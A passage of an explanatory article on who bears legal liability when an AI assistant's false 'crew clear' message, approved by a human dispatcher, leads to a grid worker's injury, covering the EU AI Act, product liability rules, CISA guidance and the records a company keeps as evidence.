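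The company is the party most likely to have to answer to the injured worker and the regulator. It has a duty to run the grid safely, and employers in many countries are liable for mistakes staff make in the course of their work. It is also responsible for its own choices, such as giving one dispatcher too many requests or removing a separate check on the crew's location. CISA states that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, but "humans" could mean the dispatcher, a manager or the system's designers. It advises companies to define these roles beforehand to avoid confusion over liability.

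The dispatcher could face discipline or, in a serious case, prosecution. A court would probably ask what a careful dispatcher would have done with the same information and time. If the screen showed that the crew's work permit was still open, approval would look careless. If it showed a false "crew clear" message that the dispatcher had no practical way to check, blaming the dispatcher would be unfair. Automation bias complicates the cases in between. Since Article 14 requires suppliers to design for this bias, a supplier would have difficulty arguing that it was unforeseeable.

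The supplier's liability to the company depends largely on the contract between them. The supplier may well blame the person who approved the action, as Amazon did when it attributed the Kiro outage to user error. The injured worker could have a separate claim under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. The worker would have to prove that the assistant was defective and caused the injury, but not that the supplier was careless. The directive doesn't cover a company's lost revenue, so it would be little help to a shop that lost sales in a payment outage.

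The AI Act sets duties for suppliers and customers but does not determine who pays compensation. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. National courts will therefore have to decide how much a human's approval reduces the supplier's responsibility, and when failing to notice an AI error counts as negligence.

Their decisions will depend heavily on what the company recorded.

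| Record | Question it would help answer |
|---|---|
| The approval request exactly as it appeared, including the age of each piece of data | Could the dispatcher have known that the crew was still there? |
| The evidence the dispatcher opened, and the time taken | Did the dispatcher check the claim? |
| The rota, and other alarms and requests at that time | Did the company allow enough time for a proper review? |
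| Training records and the dispatcher's written authority | Was the dispatcher competent, and free to refuse? |
| The model version, its instructions and the data it received | Did the assistant misread good data, or receive bad data? |
| The supplier's manual, warnings and defect notices | Had the supplier disclosed this weakness? |
| The execution log and independent sensor readings | Did the equipment do exactly what the dispatcher approved? |

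Like Google, CISA recommends that logs record AI decisions under a separate identity. It also recommends that contracts require suppliers to explain their AI features, and it wants suppliers to disclose any sign that a system can give improper advice. Such a notice could be decisive, because if the supplier had warned the company about false "crew clear" messages a month earlier, the company would have to explain why it was still relying on them.

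The company should keep these records for longer than the AI Act requires. Under the Act, customers must keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but an injured person generally has three years to bring a product liability claim. A company that deletes its logs after six months could lose the evidence that would clear its dispatcher.
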